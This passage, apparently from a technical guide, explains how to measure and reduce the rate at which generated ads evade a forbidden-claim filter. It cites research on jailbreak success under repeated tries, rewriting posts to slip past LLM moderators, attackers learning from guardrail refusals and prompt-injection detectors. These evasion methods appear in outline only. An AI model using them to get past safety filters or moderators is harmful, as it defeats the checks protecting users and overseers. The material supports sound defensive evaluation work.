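This assumes that all forbidden claims are equally easy to get past the filter. Suppose instead that the 1,000 candidates cover ten forbidden claims about Tarn, with 100 ads for each. The generator succeeds 41% of the time on two of the claims and never on the other eight, so the average is still 8.2%. With ten tries per claim, the generator will almost always succeed at least once on the two easy claims and always fail on the rest, so the average is about 20% instead of 57%. The team should therefore report a rate for each claim, so that the filter's owner can also see which claims get through.

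Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a less extreme version of this pattern when language models attempted mathematics problems and when attackers used jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw forbidden answers from a chatbot. The formula held for each problem or prompt, but the average success rate rose much more slowly because attempts on a few very hard items kept failing. The exception was a Llama model that attackers could break on every prompt within the allowed number of tries.

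If tries on the same claim are independent, putting the average rate into the formula can only overstate the result. Putting in each claim's own observed rate tends to understate it, because a claim with no successes in 100 tries gets a rate of zero and the formula predicts that it will never succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the size of this second error on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two chatbots and two judges. Predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 tries were wrong by an average of 12.0 percentage points. Their own method, which models how difficulty varies between requests, was wrong by 1.7 points. If the attacks succeed on a share $P_n$ of the requests within $n$ tries, the predicted share for $N$ tries is

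$$\hat P_N=1-(1-P_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

$\alpha$ is smaller when more of the forbidden claims are very hard to get past the filter. If the generator succeeds on 31% of forbidden claims within ten tries and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the formula predicts 56% within 100 tries. The fitted $\alpha$ applies only to the list of claims, generator, filter and judge used to measure it.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse than a trained attack called ADV-LLM on a single try, but overtook it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, one of the judges scored the random attack as successful on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

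Real tries are rarely independent, even on one claim. An advertiser who learns from each rejection can improve, while similar drafts tend to fail together. For a small number of tries, such as ten, the team can measure the evasion rate directly instead of using formulas that assume independence. It gives the generator ten tries at each claim, repeats this many times, and counts how often at least one try succeeds.

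### What a report has to state

A report of the evasion rate starts with the list of forbidden claims and how the team chose them. The rate supports a conclusion about similar claims if the team drew the list at random from past rulings, but not if it picked claims the filter was known to miss. The number of claims matters more than the number of ads. If the 1,000 candidate ads were independent, the margin of error on the 8.2% would be about 1.7 percentage points either way. But the ads cover only ten claims, two of which are easy to get past the filter, and another random list might contain no easy claims or four. The true rate for claims in general could therefore be anywhere from near zero to almost 20%.

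A report should give the number of tries separately from the number of filter queries, since best-of-10 sampling uses ten queries for each ad. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), a paper on disguising harmful text, uses a compact notation for part of this, in which $83.33\%_1^{92\%}$ means an evasion rate of 83.33% with one try and a human recognition rate of 92%. The best result with three tries was $100\%_3^{86\%}$, so the higher evasion rate came with more tries and text that people found harder to recognise. The notation doesn't show what share of texts both passed the filter and remained recognisable. If both figures in the first result describe the same texts, that share is between 75% and 83%.

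The report must also give the takeaway threshold $t$ and say who or what decided whether an ad reached it. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the judge. It tested language models as moderators of harmful Chinese posts, including posts that advertise outside contacts but not ads with implied product claims. A rewritten post counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and a judge model found the harmful meaning still recognisable. The average success rate across seven leading models was 80.3%.

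Human annotators then checked 438 rewrites that had passed. They recognised the harmful meaning in 84% of those the judge had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected, so the judge barely separated rewrites that kept the meaning from those that lost it. If these percentages apply to the paper's 80.3% success rate, the true rate is between about 67% and 82%, depending on how many of the remaining rewrites got past the moderator. The published figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, although the paper calls it a conservative lower bound.

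Near-duplicates can inflate the count of evasions. If 50 of the 82 evasions are the testimonial about Ines with different names, the team has found at most 33 distinct evasions. It should remove duplicates from all 1,000 candidates by the same rule and publish that rule. Tava counted attacks as near-duplicates if their similarity was above 0.95. Only 13% to 21% met that cutoff at the end of training, although overall variety had fallen by more than a third. Jian and colleagues grouped posts with similar meanings and tactics and kept at most 25 per group, which stops a common trick from dominating the average even when its wording varies.

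### The cost in lawful ads

Jian and colleagues did not test harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. They acknowledge that their study does not assess overall moderation quality. An evasion rate therefore needs to appear beside the filter's false-positive rate, the share of lawful ads that it blocks. The table shows invented results for a filter that gives each ad a violation score between 0 and 1.

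| Scores the filter blocks | Evasions per 1,000 candidates | Lawful ads blocked per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 160 | 2 |
| Above 0.7 | 82 | 10 |
| Above 0.5 | 35 | 50 |
| Above 0.3 | 12 | 180 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.5 prevents 47 evasions per 1,000 candidates and blocks 40 more of every 1,000 lawful ads. But a platform receives far more lawful ads than hostile ones. If one submitted ad in 100 comes from a generator like this and the rest are lawful, the lower cutoff prevents about 5 evasions and blocks about 400 more lawful ads for every 10,000 submitted. The estimate of 5 may be too high, because a generator that can search again with the new cutoff in place will find other evasions.

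The choice of lawful ads affects the result. Most lawful ads look nothing like violations, so a filter can pass nearly all of them and still block every denial such as "Tarn will not stop you catching colds." The team should report one rate for a random sample of lawful ads and another for hard negatives, which are lawful ads that resemble violations.

Platforms may also set a high cutoff for business reasons. Horwitz and Tham reported for Reuters, based on internal Meta documents, that the company banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta charged likely scammers below that cutoff higher prices to discourage them. Fortune (2025), citing the same reporting, gives an internal estimate that Meta showed up to 15 billion high-risk ads a day. Meta's spokesman said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach", and that user reports of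 scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months. The 95% cutoff applied to fraud by advertisers, not claims in individual ads, but it involves the same trade-off.

### When success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and set two conditions for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it must be meaningful to compare the underlying probabilities. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must measure the probability it is supposed to measure. To check either condition, researchers need to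 define what counts as success, which harmful requests they want to draw conclusions about, and what resources the attacker has.

Their main example of the first kind of failure is an earlier comparison of two jailbreaks on a Llama 2 chatbot. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got a single response. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

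Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that experiment to measure the effect of the extra tries. The original study had attributed the successes to the model's sampling settings, such as temperature. In the new runs on the same chatbot, single responses succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings, but the success rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero on others, and even a small chance per try often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

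In a second study, researchers gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries but sent the plain request, their baseline, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times to one of the safest models in that study and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak had reached 88%, and many others less than 60%. The judges were different, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

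The same study also shows how measurement can fail. Some of its 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Answering the allowed requests raises a model's measured attack success rate even though it breaks no rules. Comparing rates between categories is also risky because nobody has checked that the requests in each category are equally difficult.

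A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate on both. In one example, attacks succeed half the time on each system, and the judge classifies 80% of the outputs from each correctly. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues cite similar results from real models. A jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when measured with a rule-based judge, but the order reversed with a ChatGPT judge, to 64% and 36%.

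They recommend defining in advance what to measure, checking that the test requests fit that definition, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. These steps are unnecessary for red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because one confirmed evasion is enough.

### Two filter vendors

Suppose two companies, Fenwick and Oriel, sell claim filters. Fenwick advertises an evasion rate of 4%, and Oriel reports 30%. A buyer would prefer Fenwick.

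The comparison fails the first condition, because Fenwick counted single tries and Oriel counted the claims on which at least one of ten tries succeeded. Assuming independent tries, Oriel's rate for a single try could be as low as 3.5%, if all the claims are equally hard, or as high as 30%, if the generator always succeeds on three claims in ten and never on the rest. The buyer can't tell which filter is better without Oriel's results for each claim.

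Suppose Oriel repeats its test with single tries and reports 13%. Each vendor has now tested 1,000 candidates, of which 300 passed the filter, and 100 of those were real evasions. The true rate is 10% for both, so the reported rates differ only because of the judges. Fenwick's judge uses the same language model as its filter and tends to miss the same evasions. It detects only 30 of the 100 and wrongly marks 10 of the other passing ads as evasions, which gives the advertised 4%. Oriel's judge detects 80 and wrongly marks 50, which gives 13%.

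Oriel's list of forbidden claims could cause another error if it includes "Tarn is made by a family firm", which is lawful if true. The filter should pass ads that convey this claim, but Oriel would count them as evasions, which would make its own product look worse.

A fair test would use the same claims, generator, and number of tries and queries for each filter. The generator should run a separate search against each, since copy optimised against Fenwick's filter would probably make Oriel's look stronger than it is. The buyer should also set both cutoffs so that each filter blocks, say, 1% of the same lawful ads, and survey readers about a random sample of the copy that passes each filter.

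### How to read a low rate

If a generator makes 1,000 independent tries and none evades the filter, its true success rate is probably below about 0.3%, using the standard rule of thumb that the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of tries. This limit applies only to the same generator, list of claims and search budget. A better generator might succeed far more often.

Jian and colleagues measured how much the generator matters by attacking one moderator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three different models. The success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is a capable model, but on 79% of requests it refused, wrote something compliant or returned a warning. A vendor could therefore get a low evasion rate by choosing a generator that is reluctant to write misleading ads, so a report should state how often the generator refused. Some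 of the difference in success rates may also come from the judging, because each model judged its own rewrites.

The number of rewriting rounds also made a large difference. The seven leading moderators missed 38.4% of the original posts on average. After 12 rounds of rewriting based on the moderator's responses, the average success rate was 80.3%, with most of the increase in the early rounds. A team can plot its own evasion rate against the number of rounds. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final figure mainly reflects when the team stopped.

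Testing on a held-out filter shows whether evasions depend on one filter's peculiarities. Jian and colleagues submitted rewrites optimised against one moderator to others, and between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% on the original moderator. Only about a seventh of TeamCMU's ads got past the hidden classifier. A filter with a low evasion rate is also worth testing with evasions that the generator found against a different filter. If many of them pass, the low rate came from a poor search rather than a strong filter.

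A red team can use the evasions it has found to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies an old statistical method to software bugs. The method divides the number of bugs that testers reported exactly once by the total number of reports to estimate the chance that the next report will be of a new bug. A red team could group its 82 evasions by the inference readers have to make. If eight of the inferences appear only once, the chance that the next evasion relies on a new one is about $8/82$, or 10%.

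The paper calls this estimate an upper bound, but that is true only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in 53% of samples. The method also assumes independent reports, so the team should apply it to a random sample from a generator that is no longer learning.

### Generated copy and live traffic

The evasion rate on generated copy can be far higher than the share of live ads that are evasions, because most advertisers aren't trying to get past the filter and many forbidden claims in live ads are blunt enough to catch easily. If one submitted ad in 200 conveys a forbidden claim and the filter misses 17% of those, as in the first table, evasions make up fewer than one in 1,000 submitted ads. The live miss rate could be lower than 17% if real violations are cruder than the generator's, or higher if advertisers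 use tricks the generator never found.

Tencent tested *ARGUS* in a live trial and on 2,000 ads that used evasion techniques. In the live trial, human experts rechecked the system's decisions and found violation leakage of 0.92%, compared with 1.42% for the existing system. False positives fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.32%. On the ads that used evasion techniques, ARGUS missed 21.7% of violations, while a conventionally trained model missed 56.0%. The paper doesn't define the denominator for leakage, so the live and adversarial figures can't be converted into each other. ARGUS's miss rate also varied by policy. On ordinary test ads, it missed 15.8% of supplement ads that claimed to treat illness and 20.8% of ads that exploited anxiety about appearance.

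Evasions are difficult to measure in live traffic because fewer than one ad in 1,000 contains one. A random sample of 1,000 ads would often include none, and the team would have to survey readers about every ad in it. User reports take less work to collect, but someone who believes a false claim that a product prevents colds has no reason to complain about the ad. The team should also weight each ad by its number of views, since an evasion does more harm when more people see it.

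Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that their estimate predicts what the machine will find next when applied to machine-generated tests, and what users will encounter when applied to user reports. Tarn's 10% therefore applies to the generator's next evasion. To learn how often viewers will meet an unfamiliar evasion, the team would need a sample of the evasions that viewers saw.

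## Training the filter on the evasions that were found

If readers confirm that 10 of the 25 ads surveyed in a round are misleading, the team has 10 evasions with labels it can trust, but a classifier check usually needs hundreds of examples to change its behaviour reliably. The team therefore has to write more ads that mislead in the same ways, and pair them with lawful ads so that the retrained filter doesn't block everything on the same subject.

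### One round for Tarn

The team starts by grouping the confirmed evasions by the inference readers make. The testimonial about Ines misleads because readers infer that Tarn kept her well. An ad about a football team that stayed healthy belongs in the same group if it relies on the same inference, even if the two ads share no words. *MisSynth* (2025) organises synthetic training data in a similar way. A language model receives a health claim, an accurate premise and some real fallacies that connect the two, then writes new fallacies and labels each with its type.

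A model then writes variants of each evasion, changing the customer, the setting and the style but keeping the missing step. Thirty variants of each of the 10 evasions would give 300 candidate hard positives. Some will no longer convey the claim, so the team copy-tests a random 20. If readers take the claim from 18 of them, about 90% of the 300 probably still convey it, with an interval of roughly 70% to 97%. This copy test costs nearly as much as the original survey. A judge that the team has checked against readers can screen the rest, as long as the model doesn't keep rewriting a variant until the judge accepts it.

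Each hard positive also needs a hard negative that resembles it as closely as possible but doesn't convey the claim.

| Missing step | Hard positive | Matching hard negative |
|---|---|---|
| The product kept the customer well | "Half of Ines's office was off sneezing in January. Ines takes Tarn every morning. She has not missed a day this winter." | "Half of Ines's office was off sneezing in January, and so was Ines. She takes Tarn every morning and likes the small box." |
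| "If" means "only if" | "If you skip Tarn, you may catch a cold." | "Whether or not you take Tarn, you may catch a cold." |
| A healthy nose and throat means no colds | "Tarn helps maintain a healthy nose and throat all winter." | "Tarn is sold all winter. It does nothing for your nose or throat." |

Readers have to confirm a sample of the right-hand column too, because copy that looks harmless to its writer may still convey the claim.

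*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) applies the same principle to detecting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that an AI system reads. The standard training data let a classifier rely on shortcuts such as where in a conversation an attack appeared. The researchers added harmless examples that matched the attacks in everything the classifier should ignore, and attacks without their usual formatting, so formatting alone no longer predicted the label. For Tarn, this means including some hard positives that don't mention winter.

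The team then retrains the filter on the old and new examples together. It tests the new version on saved evasions from every earlier round, fresh copy from a generator that searches for copy that evades the new version, copy from a generator kept out of training, and lawful ads. The team sends any evasions the fresh search finds to readers, and the next round begins.

### Why violating examples alone cause overblocking

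Suppose half of the ads in the filter's large training set are violations. Only 50 of the ads mention winter, and 10 of those (20%) are violations, so the word "winter" counts slightly in an ad's favour. The team then adds 150 hard positives for Tarn, all of which mention winter, and no lawful ads. Now 160 of the 200 ads that mention winter (80%) are violations, and the word becomes a strong sign of a violation. The retrained filter may block "Tarn's helpline is open all winter", along with other companies' ads for winter walks and warm soup.

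Adding 150 matching lawful ads brings the share down to 160 of 350, or 46%. This is close to the overall share of one half, so the word is almost useless to the classifier, which has to use something else. That could be another shortcut. If all the hard positives name a customer and none of the hard negatives do, the classifier may learn to block ads that name customers.

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) encountered overblocking while training a hate-speech classifier. Twenty trained annotators wrote about 10,000 posts in each of four rounds, trying to make the current classifier mislabel them. Hateful posts made up 65% of the first round. After retraining on that round, the classifier correctly labelled 91% of the hateful examples in an outside test suite but only 67% of the harmless ones, a smaller share than before.

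From the second round, annotators produced half of the new material by editing posts just enough to flip the label, for instance by negating an attack or changing its target from a group of people to the local council. The final classifier scored 95% on hateful examples and 93% on harmless ones. The edited posts probably contributed a lot, although the later rounds also added more data and a nearly equal mix of hateful and harmless posts. Some of the advice given to annotators covered the same weaknesses as the test suite, which may have inflated the final scores.

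### What each check can learn

An evasion can improve a string check only if the evasion contains a pattern that lawful ads rarely use. The operator could catch "If you skip Tarn, you may catch a cold" by adding a rule for "if you skip" followed within a few words by the name of an illness. Any pattern broad enough to catch variants of the testimonial would also catch ordinary customer stories. The operator should run each proposed pattern over an archive of lawful ads before adding it. Misspellings usually call for a better way of standardising the text, because a list of them would never be complete.

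For a classifier check, the evasions become labelled training examples. The classifier should receive whole ads, because no sentence in the testimonial is a violation by itself. The examples should also vary in style, since training on stylistic variants of the same misleading content can make detectors rely less on surface style, according to the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026).

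To train an entailment check for a forbidden claim, the team pairs each hard positive with that claim and labels the pair "entailed". The team should also pair the same ad with claims that readers did not take from it, such as that Tarn helps people sleep. Otherwise the model could learn that every ad for Tarn entails every claim about Tarn. The copy test already supplies the labels for these pairs, since it asked readers about sleep and about shortening colds. Havaldar and colleagues got good results from training on implied entailments, but the results were weaker across different kinds of text, so the pairs should include other products and other claims.

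The support check has nothing to learn from the testimonial, because it was right to pass sentences that Tarn's product file supports.

### Synthetic violations at Meta

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* describes the closest industrial example of training an ad filter on synthetic hard cases. Researchers at Meta wanted to detect ads whose landing pages don't deliver what the ad promises. Their content model summarizes the ad and the landing page, including images and video, in 200 to 400 words each. A policy model then decides whether the ad is misleading, using only the two summaries and the policy.

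Splitting the task this way makes it easier to produce training data, because a model can edit a summary in seconds, while turning a real video ad into a realistic violation is hard. A third model, the augmentation model, received real ads and wrote misleading, harmless and borderline versions of their summaries. It was prompted to write both hard positives and hard negatives, and it produced four to six new examples from each original.

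Training ran in rounds. The content model summarised the ads, and the policy model trained on the real and synthetic summaries. The content model then wrote 16 summaries of each ad. It received a reward of 1 for each summary that led the policy model to the correct label, and 0 otherwise. In the next round, the policy model trained on the improved summaries.

The training set had about 120,000 ads, most of them labelled by a larger model, and the test set had about 2,000, with labels corrected by experts. The main measure was the F1 score for non-misleading ads, because blocking honest advertisers is costly.

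| Version | F1, non-misleading | F1, misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted with the policy | 64.1% | 91.8% |
| One model trained directly on the ads | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Policy model trained on real summaries | 74.2% | 92.5% |
| Adds synthetic summaries, one round | 74.8% | 92.7% |
| Three rounds | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| Three rounds, no real misleading ads | 78.2% | 93.6% |

One round of synthetic summaries added 0.54 percentage points to the main score, and three rounds added 5.04. The paper attributes the whole 5.04 points to the growing contribution of augmentation, but the content model also learned to write more useful summaries during those rounds. No version ran three rounds without synthetic examples, so the results don't separate the two effects. The score also fell to 72.3% in the second round before reaching 79.3% in the third, and a gain of 0.54 points means little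 next to swings of that size.

The last row is the most useful for a new claim filter. The team trained this version only on honest ads and violations the augmentation model had invented, and it scored within about a point of the version trained with real violations. A company could therefore start training a filter for a newly forbidden claim before collecting any ads that make that claim.

The augmentation model labelled its own variants, which is fairly safe for mismatches but less so for implied claims. When the model changes the landing page's offer, the ad and the page no longer agree, so the label follows from the edit. Whether a suggestive ad for Tarn misleads depends on how many readers will take the suggestion, and the model has no information about that. The policy model's prompt also counted an ad as misleading only if the landing page had a different topic, offer or intent, so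 an ad that implied Tarn prevents colds would pass as long as it led to a page selling Tarn.

The models in this system cooperate, since the content model is rewarded for making the policy model's task easier. No generator searched for ads that the finished filter would miss. The test ads came from the platform, not from a red team, and were not a typical sample of its ads. The precision and recall figures imply that about 77% of the weighted test set was misleading. The best version wrongly flagged about one honest ad in five, which would be far too many if most ads were honest.

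### Earlier loops with human writers

Before language models could write attacks, researchers paid people to write them. Nie, Williams and colleagues built the entailment dataset ANLI this way in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). Writers received a passage and a label, and tried to write a statement that fitted the label but that a model would get wrong. Other people checked the successful attempts. The researchers retrained the model on the results and ran three rounds. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would give 33%.

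| Adversarial training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| All three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Training on a round's attacks greatly improved performance on those attacks and did not hurt performance on earlier ones, but it gave no protection against the next round. This is partly due to the design, because each test set contains only statements that had fooled the models of the time. The owner of a claim filter can expect the same pattern, where training mostly fixes the old evasions but a fresh search finds new ones.

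In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of many more rounds. They ran 20 rounds of 550 statements each, using only ten passages. One group of writers attacked a model that the researchers updated after every round, a second attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote ordinary data without any model. On a test set written by experts, the model trained on the first group's data made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. For the first four rounds, however, the ordinary data worked better. The writers' success rate fell over time only against the updated model.

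Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues found a similar drawback in a large randomised experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on varied questions from other sources. The models in all these studies are old, and stronger ones may need less data. But a red team that stops after two or three rounds could still end up with a filter that does better against the team's own generator and worse on normal ads. Training on a mix of evasions and ordinary labelled ads is a sensible precaution.

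### Generators trained against classifiers

Several groups have since replaced the human writers with a model. In *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a generator rewrites real news articles to include a false fact, and a small classifier tries to tell the real articles from the fake ones. Each time the classifier catches a fake, the generator receives a written critique with the words that gave it away and suggestions for changing them. Each of five rounds added 500 fake and 500 real articles to the classifier's training data.

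The researchers compared training against an adaptive generator with training against one that wrote the same number of articles but never adapted. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random real article as more likely to be real than a random fake one. When the classifier could also consult retrieved news, adaptive training gave a ROC-AUC about 3 to 7 points higher, depending on the generator. The gain was 3 to 6 points on fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training. This suggests that the feedback adds something that extra data alone doesn't, although the researchers left repeated runs with different random seeds to future work.

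Li, Duarte and Li (2026), in *PeerReveal*, worked on detecting peer reviews written by AI. They trained a generator to evade four detectors at once, and gave it credit only for reviews that met standards of format, quality and length. If detector $d$ has weight $w_d$ and the review evades it to degree $e_d$, between 0 and 1, the score is

$$E=\Bigl(\sum_d w_d\sqrt{e_d}\Bigr)^2.$$

With two equally weighted detectors, a review that fools one completely and the other not at all scores 0.25, while a review that half-fools both scores 0.5. The square root steers the generator towards weaknesses that the detectors share. A red team could use the same formula with several claim filters.

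Training the detector on the generator's reviews and on adversarial rewrites of human reviews raised its score from 70.5% to 82.4% on a test set made with different models and methods. The score is the average F1 for human, AI-rewritten and fully AI-generated reviews. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human reviews, 49% of the trained generators' reviews still got past the new detector, down from 96% for the old one. The same extra training raised RoBERTa's score on that test set from 59.0% to 73.0%, but the share of the generators' reviews that got past it also rose, from 30% to 43%, so the attack needs to be rerun even when the benchmark score improves.

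None of these systems detects forbidden claims, and their labelling problem is easier, because whether an AI generated a review doesn't depend on what readers think. The value of retraining against an attacker that adapts still carries over to claim filters. Retraining also works against commercial tools like Tencent's R³, whose rewriter was trained against one fixed detector and would have to be trained again after each detector update.

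### Memorising one generator's style

A filter can stop nearly everything its training generator writes by recognising that generator's habits. In experiments by Heineking and colleagues, ad detectors trained on one naive style lost recall on other styles. Retraining can make this worse. In the hate-speech study, the first retraining doubled the classifier's F1 score on new posts from the same round, from 45% to 90%. On posts from the third round, the retrained classifier scored 63%, below the original classifier's 66%.

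Vidgen and colleagues found two causes. Annotators had reused templates and changed only the group under attack, which gave the classifier an easy pattern to learn, so the researchers banned templates. The classifier had also learned the habits of individual annotators, and its performance dropped substantially on posts by annotators who were not in its training data. From then on, about half of each test set came from such annotators.

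For Tarn, the equivalent is a second generator, built on a different model and kept out of training. It should run its own search against both the old and new filters. If retraining cuts the share of claim-conveying ads that pass from 17% to 4% for the training generator, but only from 17% to 15% for the second, the filter has mostly memorised the training generator's style. Using several models and prompts to write the training ads should help. *TeamCMU at Touché* tried this, though its results with more prompts were uneven.

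A new generator may still use familiar inferences, so the team should also hold back whole groups of evasions from training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) does this for a classifier that monitors computer hardware for concealed AI training. Five rounds of attack and defence produced 20 families of evasion strategies. The researchers trained the classifier on all but one family, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each family. A Tarn filter trained on every group except customer testimonials should catch at least some testimonials if it has learned anything general about implied claims.

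A third test uses real evasions. Jian and colleagues built their benchmark from 5,002 posts that had escaped platforms' moderation until users reported them. An ad platform could build a similar test from ads that its filter passed but a regulator later ruled against.

### Forgetting old attacks

A model trained only on new examples can lose what it learned from the old ones. *ARGUS* measured this on Tencent's ads. A model trained on the company's older policies caught 85.8% of the ads that violated them, while a model fine-tuned only on examples of new policies caught 43.2% of those same violations. Mixing in 40% of the historical data raised the rate to 78.5% and lowered recall on the new policies by only 1.5 points.

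Some labels in old data are also out of date. Tencent's archive contained ads that reviewers had marked as lawful before a new policy banned them. Tarn's archive might contain 500 testimonials marked as lawful because nobody had noticed what they implied. They would outnumber the 300 new hard positives and teach the classifier that testimonials are usually fine. ARGUS handles such conflicts by having one model argue that the ad breaks the policy and another that it doesn't, while a third consults the policy and decides. With these corrections, it caught 84.1% of the old violations and did better on the new policies than any of the simpler methods.

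The test for forgetting is to run every version of the filter on the copy from every round. The invented figures below show the share of ads conveying the claim that pass the filter.

| Filter | Copy from round 1 | Copy from round 2 | Copy from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 20% | 19% |
| After first retraining | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| After second retraining | 9% | 5% | 13% |

The second retraining fixed most of the round 2 evasions but let some of the round 1 evasions back in, raising their rate from 4% to 9%. The diagonal shows the evasion rate when each fresh search was run against the filter of the time. That rate fell only from 17% to 15% to 13%, although each retrained filter scores much better on the copy it trained on.

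*FORK* (2026) reports a real version of this table for an AI guardrail and an attacker that learns from the guardrail's refusals. Each side updated four times. The guardrail improved most in the early rounds, after which average attack success stayed between about 33% and 38%. The guardrail forgot little, but each attacker update still raised attack success by 2 to 5 points against the guardrail it faced. These tests used the same 65 cases as the training, so attack success on new cases could differ. A red team that sees such a plateau should expect little from another round with the same method.

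### Mislabelled positives

Errors in the labels become more common as the filter improves. When 27% of Tarn's passing ads conveyed the claim, nearly half of the ads the judge marked as evasions were harmless. If retraining cuts the share of passing ads that convey the claim to 5%, the same judge marks 40 of the 50 real evasions in 1,000 passing ads, along with about 238 harmless ads, so 86% of the ads it marks are harmless. A team that trained on these labels without asking readers to check them would mostly teach the filter to block lawful copy.

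Human writers produced a similar trend. In the first round of ANLI, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of statements, but the share fell to 18.3% when counting only those where other people confirmed the writer's label. About 38% of the apparent errors were therefore unconfirmed, rising to about half in the second and third rounds. Nie and colleagues also changed the models and allowed more attempts after round 1, so the improving model may not be the only reason for the rise.

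Their method of checking would not work for ads, because an ad that misleads 22% of its readers would nearly always fail. Neither would the stricter method used by Wallace and colleagues, which kept a statement only if three out of three people or four out of five agreed on its label. For Tarn, the team runs a copy test every round with new readers on a random sample of the hard positives. If many fail, the team should remove the groups they came from, or check each ad in those groups, before training again.

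### Lawful ads the team did not write

Hard negatives can fix overblocking in a team's own tests but leave it almost unchanged elsewhere. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained prompt-injection detectors with and without 419 hard negatives, all harmless prompts with security-related language. For their best detector, the hard negatives cut the false-positive rate on similar curated prompts from 48% to 0.1%. On harmless security prompts from public collections, the rate only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of hard negatives between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference, so the problem was probably the kind of examples rather than the number. Shire and Kim did not test hard negatives taken from the public collections.

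The matching ads for Tarn have the same weakness, since the team or its model wrote them all. They still help remove shortcuts, but the team should add real lawful ads for winter products and test the filter on ads from advertisers absent from the training data.

The Tarn team should sample those test ads from everything advertisers submitted, including ads that the old filter blocked and a reviewer later approved. Live ads alone would not be enough, because they have all passed the old filter and its false-positive rate on them would be close to zero. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) criticises an AI-safety study for a similar choice. The study used the guard under test to select its harmless images and rewrote any prompt that caused a false alarm, which kept its reported false-positive rate at or below 0.4%. In the paper's own experiment, a guard blocked 76% to 81% of harmless texts chosen to be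 difficult.

The cutoff also needs resetting, because retraining can raise the scores of lawful and unlawful ads alike. The team should set the old and new versions to block the same share of lawful ads before comparing how many evasions each lets through, as it would with two vendors' filters. It should check the winter ads separately, because a filter can block only 1% of lawful ads overall while blocking a third of the winter ones.
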